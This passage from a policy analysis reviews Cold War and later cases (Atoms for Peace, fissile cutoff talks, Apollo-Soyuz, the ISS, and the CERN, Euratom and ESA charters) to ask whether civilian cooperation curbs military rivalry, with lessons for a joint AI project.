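Strauss warned Eisenhower that hydrogen bombs would weaken the plan. A hydrogen bomb needs only a fraction of the fissile material in an atomic bomb of similar power, so the Soviet Union could build a knockout force even after giving up much of its uranium. No one in Washington knew how much material the Soviet Union had, either. According to the Eisenhower Foundation's *Atomic Energy Commission Memorandum to President Eisenhower on Soviet Thermonuclear Capabilities (1953)*, Strauss advised on 17 September that the idea deserved more study but was impractical for now.

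Soviet officials raised a different problem when private talks began in early 1954. They asked how Washington could slow the spread of nuclear weapons by helping other countries run power reactors, which produce plutonium. NuclearPolicy101 treats this as a fair objection. Eisenhower and Strauss had found a way to protect the uranium in the bank, but they had not considered the plutonium its borrowers would make.

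Moscow rejected the plan in a diplomatic note on 27 April and then publicly in the newspaper *Pravda* on 29 May. The CIA's *Pravda Article on Atomic Pool Proposal* summarises the argument that the bank would cover only a small quantity of material and that the arms race would intensify. As in 1946, the Soviet government wanted a ban on atomic weapons before anything else.

American officials looked for a solution to the plutonium problem. A study under Bowie recommended that the new agency run its own fuel plants, so that developing countries would not need to enrich uranium or extract plutonium themselves. In the 1956 negotiations over the agency, the American delegate proposed that countries with agency-assisted power reactors hand over their spent fuel for safekeeping. India, the Soviet Union and several developing countries objected, and Washington told the delegate to give way.

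NuclearPolicy101 gives three reasons for this retreat. Eisenhower did not want to lose the agency, and he thought affordable nuclear power was at least ten years away. Most importantly, his administration worried much more about hundreds of Soviet bombs than about a few bombs in a new country. Some countries that received civilian aid, including India, later used it for weapons.

### The bank and the arsenals in numbers

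The bank never opened. The Soviet Union did not agree to the scheme, and Atoms for Peace became "a banner for nuclear commerce", according to the Idaho National Laboratory's history of its own site. Congress changed the law in August 1954 to let American firms export nuclear technology to countries that promised not to use it for weapons. The government trained foreign scientists, declassified hundreds of studies and helped friendly countries build small research reactors. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Research Reactors for Foreign Application* includes one precaution, a National Security Council rule that the fuel for these reactors should not be of weapons quality.

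The IAEA opened in 1957 but had very little fuel. The United States promised it 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235, the Soviet Union 50 kilograms and Britain 20. The agency now treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235, in highly enriched form, as roughly enough for one bomb. By that measure, the American pledge was equivalent to about 200 bombs and the Soviet pledge to 2.

The American pledge to the agency was small compared with military production. According to *We can't go on the way we are* (Burr, 2010), a collection of declassified documents, American output in 1960 was enough for more than 7,000 weapons a year, up from about 140 in 1950–51. At the 1960 rate, the whole pledge equalled about ten days of production. This comparison is rough because weapons need different amounts of material and many use plutonium, but the pledge would be small on any reasonable assumption.

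Over Eisenhower's eight years in office, the American stockpile grew from 1,005 weapons to more than 20,000, according to the Arms Control Association. The Soviet figures are less certain, but Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen estimated in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the stockpile grew from about 120 weapons in 1953 to 1,600 in 1960.

Atoms for Peace did not cause the American build-up. Hewlett and Holl show that the Atomic Energy Commission was already building very large additions to its plants in November 1952, before Eisenhower took office. There is also no sign that the plan slowed the build-up. Eisenhower approved civilian sharing and military expansion side by side, as one would expect in a case of displacement, but no military work had to move because the bomb programme had never been part of the shared one.

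### Why proposals to stop production failed

The bank's largest gap was that it did nothing about new production. Eisenhower tried to close it with a cutoff, an agreement to stop making fissile material for weapons. At a White House meeting on 11 September 1956, his disarmament adviser, Harold Stassen, proposed that international inspectors ensure that all future production went to non-weapons uses. Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, replied that "we would have to revise all our war plans". Eisenhower disagreed, partly because he feared that many more countries would get the bomb. He also believed that a cutoff would leave the United States with a "very substantial nuclear capability".

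The United States offered the cutoff in 1957 as part of an all-or-nothing package, which the Soviet Union rejected. The British disliked it too. In April 1958 they argued that even a temporary shutdown of nuclear plants could mean economic ruin, because the country was so short of electricity. A month later they said they could accept a cutoff if it was properly verified and the Americans supplied the material to complete Britain's weapons programme. That July the two governments signed an agreement that led to an exchange of weapons designs and fissile material. Even so, British officials were still refusing to support a cutoff in 1964.

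The American military resisted the proposed cutoff even though the United States had a large lead. In February 1960, when Herter put the advantage at ten to one, Defense Secretary Thomas Gates and General Nathan Twining, Radford's successor, told the National Security Council that they needed more fissile material for air defence and anti-missile weapons. Twining also worried about tritium, a form of hydrogen that the weapons needed and that decays within years. Eisenhower dismissed Gates's objections as "one-sided and in a vacuum", pointing out that a cutoff would also hold back Soviet weapons and that inspection would give the United States "broad access all through the Soviet Union". Such access was unlikely to appeal to Moscow, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, turned the proposal down.

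In August 1960 the Americans offered to set aside 30,000 kilograms of uranium-235 for peaceful uses if the Soviet Union did the same. By 1962 they were willing to go up to 50,000 kilograms. By the same rough measure as before, the first amount equalled about two months of American production and the second about three and a half months. Officials noted in an internal paper that equal transfers would exhaust the Soviet stockpile first.

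The Joint Chiefs dropped their opposition to a cutoff in 1961, when they calculated that one in mid-1963 would leave the United States with three times as much nuclear material as the Soviet Union. They concluded that this "would not be disadvantageous", provided that verification worked, a test ban held and the agreement did not cover tritium. But the Soviet Union was catching up, and by 1968 the chiefs could no longer rule out "a potential for significant disadvantage to US interests". Glenn Seaborg, who then ran the Atomic Energy Commission, later wrote that the US government lost interest because its lead was shrinking so quickly. President Nixon let the matter rest in March 1969.

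The Soviet Union had the opposite problem. In February 1964 its negotiator, Semyon Tsarapkin, asked why his country should accept a halt in production when the Americans had been making fissile material for five years longer. The Soviet Union proposed its own cutoff in 1982, when it had more nuclear weapons than the United States. Burr notes that in 2010 Pakistan was blocking talks on a cutoff treaty because it feared that its stock had fallen behind India's.

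Being ahead did not guarantee support for a cutoff, as Gates and Twining showed, but governments that were behind or unsure of their lead had little interest in one. For a state that is behind, a freeze makes its rival's advantage permanent. The Chinese government might view an AI agreement that fixed today's shares of computing power similarly.

In 1964, President Johnson ended US production of highly enriched uranium for weapons without waiting for a treaty. By then the country had an enormous stock. Military demand for a material can fall simply because the armed forces have enough of it, so a drop in production is weak evidence that a peace plan is working.

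Verification would have been expensive, though perhaps not impossible. An American study of 1960 estimated that inspectors would need nearly 370 staff at a single enrichment plant to become suspicious if someone diverted 0.5 per cent of its output. A worldwide system would need about 13,000. Losses below 1 per cent of a year's production would be hard to detect, and for a country that made enough material for 7,000 weapons a year, 1 per cent was enough for 70. Two states with thousands of bombs each could probably tolerate that, but a much smaller loss could start an arsenal in a country with none.

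### Megatons to Megawatts

Large amounts of weapons uranium reached power stations only after the Cold War. The United States stopped making plutonium for weapons in 1988, mainly for environmental reasons, and announced in July 1992 that it would produce no more fissile material for weapons. Russia, Britain, France and China announced or began similar halts during the 1990s.

In 1993 the United States agreed to buy uranium from dismantled Russian warheads, under a programme called Megatons to Megawatts. Russian plants diluted 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium until it was suitable only for reactors, and American power stations used it as fuel. The last shipment arrived in 2013. The 500 tonnes were roughly ten thousand times the amount the Soviet Union pledged to the IAEA in the 1950s.

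Strauss had suggested dilution forty years earlier, so lack of a method does not explain the delay. By 1993 the Soviet Union had collapsed, arms treaties had left Russia with thousands of surplus warheads, and Russia needed money. Military demand had fallen before Russia handed over the uranium, so the programme is poor evidence that civilian sharing can reduce that demand. It may have helped make the cuts last, because uranium burned in a reactor cannot go back into a warhead.

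### Whether anyone really tried the plan

The shared fuel bank at the centre of Atoms for Peace never opened, so defenders of the plan can fairly say that its effects were never tested. Nobody knows whether running the bank for a few years would have made Washington and Moscow trust each other more. But the American papers help to explain why it never opened. The Americans designed it to preserve their lead, and the Soviet government had little reason to join a scheme that would widen the gap in relative terms while the arms race went on.

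Supporters can also point to the plan's legacy. The Arms Control Association credits it with the IAEA, the idea of safeguards and the norm against the spread of nuclear weapons, and regards the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty as a refined version of Eisenhower's efforts. It cites Argentina, Brazil, Taiwan and South Korea as cases where this system detected and defeated attempts to divert civilian material. The number of nuclear-armed states is still in single digits, far below what many people feared in the 1950s and 1960s.

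These are considerable achievements, but they mostly concern countries that did not yet have the bomb. The American stockpile peaked at about 31,000 weapons in 1967, ten years after the IAEA opened. If AI followed the same pattern, a civilian project might do more to restrain latecomers than to calm the leading rivals.

The American documents are good evidence of motive because officials wrote many of them for each other. In 1961, the State Department planner George McGhee told President Kennedy's disarmament adviser that the Soviets were unlikely to accept a cutoff proposal, "but our public posture would be improved". The evidence for Soviet motives is weaker because much of it is what Soviet diplomats told Americans and what American intelligence guessed.

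A single case cannot show how fast the arsenals would have grown without Eisenhower's speech. They might have grown just as quickly, or somewhat faster. Atoms for Peace is evidence against the idea that a government will stop pursuing military advantage once it has offered to share a technology's civilian benefits. But it cannot show what happens when two rivals put their material into a common project, because the United States and the Soviet Union never did.

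## Archival evidence on space: joint missions beside military programmes

The United States and the Soviet Union never pooled their uranium, but they did dock two spacecraft in orbit in July 1975. Both countries ran military space programmes throughout the preparations for that mission. Their records therefore allow a more direct test than the fuel bank did of whether cooperating on a civilian project reduced either government's military ambitions in the same field.

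### The American split of 1958

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. Congress responded in July 1958 by creating a civilian space agency, NASA. The founding law, reproduced in NASA's *National Aeronautics and Space Act of 1958 (Unamended)* (1958), declares that the United States should use space for "peaceful purposes" and for everyone's benefit. The next subsection assigns weapons, military operations and defence research to the Department of Defense and the rest to NASA, with the president deciding unclear cases.

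The law that created NASA linked it to the military. It directed NASA and the defence agencies to share discoveries that were useful to each other. It also set up a committee through which NASA and the Pentagon would keep each other informed, and it let NASA borrow serving officers. In effect, Congress provided for both displacement and spillover. NASA was a national body rather than a joint project, but it later represented the United States in joint missions.

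The Soviet Union did not separate civilian from military spaceflight. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *U.S.-Soviet Cooperation in Space* (1985), a study for Congress, the Soviet air force trained the cosmonauts and the Strategic Rocket Force launched all the rockets. NASA negotiated with the Soviet Academy of Sciences, whose scientists needed permission even to post a technical letter abroad.

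### How "peaceful" came to mean "non-aggressive"

The two subsections of the American law are consistent only if defence counts as a peaceful purpose. This reading mattered because the United States wanted to photograph the Soviet Union from orbit. As early as 1955, Eisenhower's advisers had hoped that a scientific satellite would set a precedent for flying over other countries without permission. The Soviet Union set that precedent itself when it launched Sputnik during the International Geophysical Year. In August 1960 an American Corona satellite returned the first film of Soviet territory taken from orbit.

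In December 1962 Senator Albert Gore Sr. told the United Nations that space should be used only for peaceful purposes, by which he meant "nonaggressive and beneficial" ones. Under this American interpretation, a military activity was acceptable if it was consistent with the UN Charter, which allows self-defence. *Surveillance from Space*, published in Air & Space Forces Magazine in 1963, compared a spy satellite to a ship watching a foreign coast from the high seas, which everyone agreed was legal.

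Others wanted a stricter rule. According to United Nations records, one delegate in the same round of debates complained that the General Assembly had not distinguished lawful activities in space from gathering information on other states' territory. The Soviet Union had also wanted to outlaw spying from orbit, but it flew its first successful spy satellite in April 1962 and had stopped pressing for a ban by late 1963.

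The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 made the American reading hard to overturn. It reserves the Moon and other celestial bodies "exclusively for peaceful purposes" but does not apply that phrase to Earth orbit. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Reconsidering the Rules for Space Security* describes the treaty as a bargain in which the United States gained a legal right to fly reconnaissance satellites over other countries in return for accepting duties such as liability for damage.

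If an AI project's charter used the word "peaceful" without defining it, members could read it as "non-aggressive" and count intelligence analysis, missile warning and cyber defence as peaceful. The founders of the European Space Agency and the space station also had to decide how to word their commitment to peaceful use.

### Cooperation and military activity by date

| Period | Civilian cooperation | Military activity |
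|---|---|---|
| 1962 | Talks begin in March and lead to an agreement in December | First successful Soviet spy satellite in April; American and Soviet nuclear explosions at high altitude from July to November |
| 1963 | Kennedy proposes a joint Moon expedition in September | The United States prepares nuclear-armed missiles for use against satellites |
| 1968–1972 | Docking talks begin in October 1970; the two governments sign a space agreement in May 1972 | First series of Soviet anti-satellite tests, October 1968 to December 1971 |
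| 1973–1975 | Crews train together; Apollo and Soyuz dock in July 1975 | The Soviet Union launches an armed station in June 1974 and fires its cannon in January 1975 |
| 1976–1977 | The two governments renew their agreement in May 1977 | Soviet anti-satellite tests resume in February 1976; Ford orders an American weapon in January 1977 |

The 1962 agreement is named after its negotiators, Hugh Dryden of NASA and Anatoli Blagonravov of the Soviet Academy. They planned for the two countries to exchange weather data, map the Earth's magnetic field and experiment with communications satellites. On 9 July, while they were still negotiating, the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton nuclear bomb about 400 kilometres above the Pacific in a test called Starfish Prime. The radiation crippled several satellites, including Ariel 1, a joint British-American scientific mission launched less than three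 months earlier. The Soviet Union carried out its own nuclear explosions above Kazakhstan that autumn, two of them during the Cuban missile crisis.

Little came of the agreement. *History of U.S.-Soviet Cooperation in Space*, a chapter of the congressional study, records that the Soviet weather data arrived late and in poor condition. Soviet scientists received experimental transmissions by satellite but declined to send any, and a joint book on space medicine was not published until 1975. Cooperation this limited could hardly have changed either country's defence policy, so its failure to do so is very weak evidence about whether closer cooperation could.

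Kennedy made a much larger offer on 20 September 1963, when he asked the UN General Assembly why the first flight to the Moon should be a matter of national competition. In November, ten days before he was assassinated, he told NASA's administrator, James Webb, to prepare proposals for working with the Soviet Union. Webb's report advised caution, and President Johnson went back to small first steps, most of which Moscow rejected or ignored. Kennedy's administration had meanwhile been preparing missiles for use against satellites, and these stayed on Johnston Island in the Pacific until 1974.

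### Apollo-Soyuz and what happened around it

The joint Apollo-Soyuz mission of 1975 is the closest the Cold War came to a real test of whether a civilian international project can reduce a military race. Talks on a common docking system began in October 1970. NASA's *50 Years Ago* traces the talks up to the Moscow summit, where President Nixon and the Soviet premier, Aleksei Kosygin, signed a space agreement on 24 May 1972. Apollo and Soyuz docked on 17 July 1975 and stayed together for two days.

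Apollo's cabin held pure oxygen at a third of normal air pressure, while Soyuz carried ordinary air at full pressure. Astronomy's *50 years since the 'Handshake in Space'* (2025) describes how engineers solved this problem by lowering the pressure in Soyuz to two-thirds of normal and building a separate module as an airlock. The Americans entered the module, shut the hatch behind them and added nitrogen until the air matched that in Soyuz.

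Apollo-Soyuz let the United States and the Soviet Union cooperate without sharing much technology. Each country kept its own rocket, spacecraft and control centre, and the two had to agree mainly on the docking system. Members of a joint AI project would have to share more, because they would be building the model together. This would probably create stronger ties than Apollo-Soyuz did, but it would also give defence ministries more knowledge they could use in military programmes.

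Leaders kept the joint mission separate from other issues. In 1971 Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told NASA's negotiators, "As long as you stick to space, do anything you want to do," and did not ask them to discuss weapons.

The Soviet Union continued its military work in orbit while preparing for the Apollo-Soyuz mission. Between 1973 and 1976 it launched three Almaz stations, designed for military crews who would photograph targets on the ground. It announced them under the name Salyut, which it also used for its civilian stations. Salyut 3 carried a cannon adapted from an aircraft gun. Controllers fired it in January 1975, with no crew on board, six months before the Apollo-Soyuz docking.

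At first sight, the record of Soviet anti-satellite tests is more encouraging for supporters of cooperation. The Soviet weapon was a satellite that manoeuvred close to its target and exploded. The first series of tests ended in December 1971 and the second began in February 1976. The gap covers the 1972 agreement, all the preparations and the Apollo-Soyuz flight.

Soviet leaders may well have wanted to avoid an embarrassing explosion while their cosmonauts were training in Houston. But the first treaties limiting nuclear missiles, signed in the same years, could also explain the pause in testing, as could the fact that tests had already shown by the end of 1971 that the weapon could work. The tests resumed seven months after the docking, while the two sides were still discussing further missions. If the joint project caused the pause, its effect lasted about as long as the project did, and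 the Soviet Union kept the weapon.

### Ford's decision in January 1977

American files are much better evidence of motive. In July 1976, a year after the docking, President Ford ordered better protection for American satellites. His order, published by the State Department as *National Security Decision Memorandum 333*, cited his concern about "the emerging Soviet anti-satellite capability". Ford also asked what the United States could do to Soviet satellites. His national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, replied in *U. S. Anti-Satellite Capability* (1976) that it could do nothing. The missiles on Johnston Island were gone, and work on a non-nuclear replacement had received little emphasis.

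A panel of outside experts then studied the question, and Robert Smith of the National Security Council staff summarised its findings that November in *Final Report of the Ad Hoc NSC Space Panel*. The panel wanted an anti-satellite weapon by the end of 1980, mainly to counter a handful of Soviet satellites and not simply because the Soviet Union had such a weapon. These satellites tracked American warships and sent their positions straight to Soviet ships and submarines armed with long-range missiles. Without them, the Soviet navy would have to rely on aircraft and submarines to find its targets, and the American fleet could already deal with both.

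The panel considered and rejected military restraint in space. It thought a ban on possessing anti-satellite weapons would be impossible to verify. It also expected that in a war the Soviet Union would attack American satellites whenever this was militarily useful, whether or not the United States could respond. Smith listed tight budgets, arms control and "other international policy factors" as possible constraints on the programme. Some intelligence officials objected because they feared that an American weapon would provoke more Soviet interference with spy satellites.

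On 18 January 1977, two days before he left office, Ford approved the anti-satellite programme. The State Department's text of *National Security Decision Memorandum 345* calls for an interceptor that could destroy between six and ten important satellites in low orbit within a week, along with electronic means of disabling others. Neither this order nor the declassified part of Smith's memorandum mentions Apollo-Soyuz. If the joint mission had reduced Washington's interest in such weapons, these papers would probably mention it, even if only to dismiss it as an argument.

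The panel's argument also shows why a joint mission had so little to offer. The Soviet satellites gave the Soviet navy an advantage by locating American ships, and sharing science would not have made those ships harder to find.

### What the budgets show

*Space Activities of the U.S. Government*, an official table of space budgets, shows civilian and military spending over forty years. The figures below are in millions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation.

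| Fiscal year | NASA (space only) | Department of Defense (space) |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 261 | 490 |
| 1961 | 926 | 814 |
| 1965 | 5,138 | 1,574 |
| 1969 | 3,822 | 2,013 |
| 1972 | 3,071 | 1,407 |
| 1975 | 2,915 | 1,892 |
| 1981 | 4,992 | 4,828 |
| 1982 | 5,528 | 6,679 |
| 1985 | 6,925 | 12,768 |
| 1989 | 10,097 | 17,906 |
| 1995 | 12,543 | 10,644 |

Military space spending exceeded NASA's in 1959 and 1960, fell below it during the race to the Moon, and overtook it again in fiscal 1982. The cooperation agreement lapsed that same year, but Congress had already voted most of the money, so the lapse cannot explain the rise.

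The years around Apollo-Soyuz are the most relevant. Military space spending fell by 30 per cent between 1969 and 1972, before the agreement could have had any effect. Nixon had cancelled the air force's crewed space station in 1969. Spending then rose every year from the 1972 agreement to the 1975 docking, and continued to rise afterwards. Most of the increase up to 1975 was inflation, since consumer prices rose by more than a quarter in those three years. Between 1975 and 1982, however, military space spending roughly doubled after inflation, while NASA's hardly grew.

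These totals measure military demand only roughly, because they combine weapons with weather, navigation and communications satellites, and because some of NASA's money paid for a shuttle that also carried military cargo. They can rule out a large fall in that demand after the joint mission, but not a small one that other pressures outweighed.

NASA put the mission's cost at $214 million, not counting about $100 million of leftover Apollo equipment. The $214 million, spread over several years, was about a ninth of what the Pentagon spent on space in 1975 alone.

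### The rules that did limit weapons

Some military activity in space did stop, and in each case a weapons treaty was in force. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in space, in the atmosphere and under water. Neither superpower repeated the nuclear explosions it had set off in space in 1962.

The Outer Space Treaty went further and forbade its members to place nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit or on celestial bodies. No country is known to have done so since. But the ban did not cover missiles that only pass through space, and the nuclear-armed missiles on Johnston Island remained legal because they were based on the ground. The Soviet Union also built a rocket that could send a warhead part of the way round the world and bring it down before it completed an orbit. Robert McNamara, the American defence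 secretary, said in November 1967 that this did not break the treaty.

The ban was easier to agree on because neither side badly wanted nuclear weapons in orbit. A bomb in orbit is harder to aim and maintain than one in a silo, and both countries had many silos. In the terms of the worked example, the advantage was worth less than the programme would have cost. The ban may face a harder test now, because since 2024 the United States has accused Russia of developing an orbital nuclear weapon for use against satellites.

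On 26 May 1972, two days after the space agreement and at the same summit, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and an interim agreement on offensive missiles. Both forbade each side to interfere with the other's "national technical means of verification", a phrase that covered the spy satellites each used to count the other's missiles. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty also banned space-based missile defences.

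The later documents mention this rule but not the joint mission. In his order, Ford said the United States would continue to stress non-interference with satellites that the treaties protected, and he directed the new weapon mainly at Soviet satellites that they did not. He also told the arms control agency to look for ways to restrict weapons that could reach higher orbits. Ford still wanted an anti-satellite weapon, but the rule affected which one he asked for.

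As the panel warned, the protection did not cover many American military satellites, because they did not verify anything. In January 1979 American and Soviet negotiators met in Bern to discuss a wider agreement. President Carter's national security adviser supplied *Instructions to the US Delegation to the ASAT Talks with the Soviets* (Brzezinski, 1979). The Soviet Union held no anti-satellite tests between May 1978 and April 1980, a period that includes all of these talks. The talks produced no treaty, and in September 1985 an American fighter launched a missile that destroyed a satellite.

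The closest equivalent for AI would be an agreement that let defence ministries keep most of their systems but banned a few actions, such as interfering with a rival's missile warning. Governments could sign that without building anything together. A joint project might give them a place to negotiate it, but Apollo-Soyuz did not do that for the 1972 treaties, which came out of separate talks on nuclear missiles.

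### Contacts, habits and technical trust

Defenders of joint missions usually argue that people who have worked together learn to trust each other and keep talking when their governments quarrel, which is a more modest claim than that the missions lead to disarmament. Cross (2022), in *International Cooperation during the Space Race*, argues that Kennedy and Khrushchev left just enough room for scientists and space officials to ease tensions and develop norms of cooperation.

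The Office of Technology Assessment examined this claim in 1985, when Congress wanted to revive cooperation as an alternative to an arms race in space. Its staff interviewed participants in both countries and concluded that cooperation had usually grown out of good relations, with little evidence that it could produce them. They also found little connection between Apollo-Soyuz and American military space programmes, and the number of Soviet military launches stayed high. The study found no agreement on whether relations would have been worse without the joint mission, and it could not draw on internal Soviet papers.

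Some cooperation continued after the agreement lapsed in 1982. A Soviet satellite carried monkeys and four American medical devices, and scientists went on exchanging data about Venus. Three American instruments travelled on the Soviet probes to Halley's Comet, although they had to go through German and Hungarian partners and Soviet officials would not acknowledge them. The two countries also helped to run a satellite system that located ships and aircraft in distress.

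The Americans learned a good deal about a secretive country through joint work. The office cites an estimate that official exchanges supplied about 90 per cent of the scientific and technical information that the United States received from the Soviet Union. Thomas Paine, who ran NASA during the first Moon landing, thought that Apollo-Soyuz had made the Soviet space programme more open.

The openness of the joint missions was poorly suited to calming a military race. In a stag hunt, cooperation can reassure each side that the other has no secret programme, but in space each government already knew that the other had a military one. Cosmonauts could show the Americans everything in a Soyuz, and the Americans could believe all they were told about it, without learning anything reassuring about Almaz, the Soviet military space station programme.

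Fears that the Soviet Union would gain military knowledge from Apollo-Soyuz also seem to have been exaggerated. Some critics thought the Soviets had learned useful methods of managing complex projects, but a 1980 Congressional Research Service report found no evidence of harm to either side. The mission's narrow design probably explains much of this, so the result gives little reason to expect that a project sharing its main technology would be as safe.

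Neither country made cooperation depend on military restraint, which the expulsion penalty in the worked example would require. The two governments renewed their space agreement in May 1977, after the Soviet Union had resumed testing anti-satellite weapons and Ford had ordered an American one. The United States did cut cooperation back later, but over human rights and the invasion of Afghanistan, and it finally let the agreement lapse over martial law in Poland. The lapse was meant as a protest, and the Office of Technology Assessment noted that few people expected it to change Soviet behaviour.

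The strongest case for lasting benefits comes from the 1990s. Shuttles docked with the Russian station Mir using equipment descended from the Apollo-Soyuz mechanism, and Astronomy reports that Thomas Stafford, the American commander of 1975, helped bring Russia into the shared programme. By then the Soviet Union had collapsed, and Washington wanted to keep Russian rocket engineers from selling their skills elsewhere. American military space spending fell by about 40 per cent between 1989 and 1995. As with the uranium from Russian warheads, the rivalry had faded before the large-scale sharing began. The old contacts made it easier to cooperate once both governments wanted to.

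### The shared station and the 2021 test

The International Space Station is a far deeper partnership than Apollo-Soyuz. Crews have lived on it continuously since November 2000. Its American and Russian sections depend on each other because the American section supplies much of the electricity and the Russian section supplies most of the thrust that keeps the station in orbit. If mutual dependence on a civilian project could restrain a military programme anywhere, one would expect to see that effect here.

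On 15 November 2021 the Russian defence ministry fired a missile at Kosmos 1408, a dead Soviet spy satellite, and broke it into more than 1,500 pieces large enough to track. Four Americans, a German and two Russians were aboard the International Space Station at the time. They closed hatches between the modules and sheltered in their docked capsules in case they had to leave.

The United States had also destroyed a satellite in 2008, while it was a partner in the station, but at a much lower altitude, so the debris soon burned up. China and India, which were not partners, destroyed satellites in 2007 and 2019. Partnership in the station therefore does not distinguish the countries that tested such weapons from those that did not.

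The partnership survived the Russian test and even the full invasion of Ukraine three months later. In June 2022, flight controllers used the engines of a Russian cargo ship to move the station out of the way of a fragment of Kosmos 1408.

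## What the charters of civilian organisations say about military use

The 1998 space station agreement gave Russia's partners little ground for objecting to the 2021 missile test, because its rules apply only to the station. The agreement, a schedule to the Government of Canada's *Civil International Space Station Agreement Implementation Act* (1999), does not affect the partners' rights in "activities unrelated to the Space Station".

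Governments can argue over such wording for years, and their negotiators often have written instructions on what they may not concede. Charters are therefore good evidence of what states will give up for a shared civilian project, but much weaker evidence of what they would have done without one. CERN, the atomic energy community Euratom and the European Space Agency all faced the same question as the station's partners, and each settled it differently.

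### CERN and the missing reactor

CERN has the strictest clause of the four. Its convention (FCDO, 1960) commits the laboratory to "have no concern with work for military requirements" and to publish its results or make them generally available. The publication rule helps to enforce the ban on military work, since a government would struggle to run a secret weapons project in a laboratory that has to publish what it finds. Disputes between members over what the convention means go to the International Court of Justice if the council cannot settle them.

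CERN's founders made its ban on military work easy to keep by choosing equipment with little military use. *I. I. Rabi and the Birth of CERN* (Krige, 2004) traces this choice to the American physicist Isidor Rabi, who proposed in June 1950 that European governments pool their money for a physics laboratory. His model was Brookhaven, a laboratory founded jointly by nine American universities, which had both a particle accelerator and a research reactor. Many European physicists assumed they would get both too, but Rabi insisted on the accelerator alone. He thought a reactor would tie the laboratory to atomic power, and each government would then put its own interests and private dealings with Washington first.

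A reactor would also have kept West Germany out, because a 1946 law imposed by the occupying powers banned Germans from building reactors or doing applied nuclear physics. Krige adds in a later exchange of letters in Physics Today, *CERN's early history revisited*, that the French were actively promoting a reactor at the time. With only accelerators, the laboratory could help German physicists recover while limiting them to non-military research.

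So the clause probably held largely because particle physics had little direct value for weapons. Its indirect value was greater. Alan Waterman, who ran America's National Science Foundation, said in 1952 that some of the country's most vital weapons had come from open basic research abroad. President Truman had backed the hydrogen bomb a few months before Rabi made his proposal, and the physicist Edward Teller wanted at least a quarter of American physicists to do war work. As Krige points out, it suited the US government for Europeans to do and publish basic physics while its own physicists went back to the weapons laboratories. American scientists could also learn at CERN what their foreign colleagues were capable of.

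CERN's members kept their own military programmes, which the organisation's convention did not cover. Britain had tested an atomic bomb in 1952, two years before the laboratory opened, and France tested one in 1960. Sweden and Switzerland, both neutral founding members, studied nuclear weapons for years before deciding not to build them.

The council has punished a state once for what its army did elsewhere. Chatham House notes that it suspended Russia's observer status in March 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. But the war continued, and an observer has much less to lose than a member.

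A laboratory that trained frontier models would be closer to Brookhaven, which had a reactor, than to CERN, because defence ministries could use its main product directly. CERN's publication rule would also be awkward to copy, because every army could download the models the laboratory released. Petropoulos and colleagues propose keeping the most dangerous models on the laboratory's own servers, but outsiders would then lose the simplest way to check whether it was doing military work.

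### Euratom and the French bomb

France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed the Euratom treaty in March 1957. They wanted to share nuclear power, which meant sharing reactors, which Rabi had kept out of CERN. They soon had to argue about nuclear weapons too.

Jean Monnet, the French official behind Europe's coal and steel community, wanted Euratom to be exclusively peaceful. In January 1956 his committee of party and trade union leaders called for this, which would have required members to renounce nuclear weapons. Guy Mollet, who became France's prime minister soon afterwards, at first agreed, but the French armed forces, the Gaullists and much of the country's atomic energy commission disagreed.

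If all of Euratom's members had renounced nuclear weapons, the sacrifice would have fallen almost entirely on France. West Germany had promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its territory, and Italy's peace treaty barred it from having any. Britain, which already had the bomb, was staying out of Euratom. Renunciation would therefore have given France the same status as West Germany and left it permanently behind Britain, at a time when French leaders doubted that they could rely on American protection.

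Paul-Henri Spaak, the Belgian foreign minister who led the negotiations, suggested that members hold off on the bomb for a few years instead of renouncing it for good. In July 1956 Mollet told the National Assembly that France would not explode a bomb before 1961 but would keep working on one. This offer would have delayed France very little, since it was unlikely to have a bomb much sooner. In November, with the treaty still under negotiation, the defence ministry and the atomic energy commission secretly agreed on preparations for a test. The final treaty contained no moratorium, and France exploded its first bomb in the Algerian desert in February 1960.

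The *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) has no general clause requiring peaceful use. Its first article gives Euratom the task of helping nuclear industries grow quickly, without saying what the industries may be for. Euratom inspectors check that nuclear material is used as its owner has declared, and the declared use can be making weapons.

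Under Article 84 of the Euratom treaty, inspectors may not discriminate between materials according to their intended use, so they can follow uranium or plutonium through a civilian plant even if it is destined for a warhead. But safeguards "may not extend to materials intended to meet defence requirements" once a state has begun to process them specially for that purpose, or to the finished material in a military establishment. Another article provides for secrecy when publishing Euratom's research results might harm a member's defence interests, whereas CERN has to publish its results.

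This was a real but limited concession by France. Euratom inspectors gained access to civilian nuclear plants in a country with its own bomb programme, and later to those in Britain, which already had a large nuclear arsenal when it joined in 1973. But France would probably have preferred no Euratom to one that required it to give up the bomb. In the terms of the worked example, France valued the weapon more than the joint project, and its partners decided that a community with France was still worth having.

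The same compromise would work less well for AI. Euratom can track plutonium until it enters a military workshop and record how much went in, but someone could copy an AI model without anything going missing from the inspectors' accounts. Inspectors could count the chips transferred to military use, but the defence ministry might already have plenty of its own.

### The European Space Agency and the word "peaceful"

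The European Space Agency (ESA) dates from 1975, and its convention limits it to "exclusively peaceful purposes". The phrase appears in both the preamble and the article on the agency's purpose. In practice, the restriction has been much looser than CERN's, although the word "exclusively" makes it sound as strict.

Parsonson, in *Europe in Space*, asked ESA in 2026 what it understood by "peaceful purposes" in its convention. The agency replied that the convention prohibits aggressive activities that threaten or breach the peace, and that it can therefore develop defence technology for its members. This is the "non-aggressive" reading that the United States had promoted since the early 1960s. Sarah Madden, a space lawyer whom Parsonson quotes, says that ESA stayed out of security and defence in its early years but has used the broader reading for at least two decades. Member states vote on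 the agency's programmes and have approved some with defence uses, so in effect they decide together what counts as peaceful, and they can change that decision without amending the convention.

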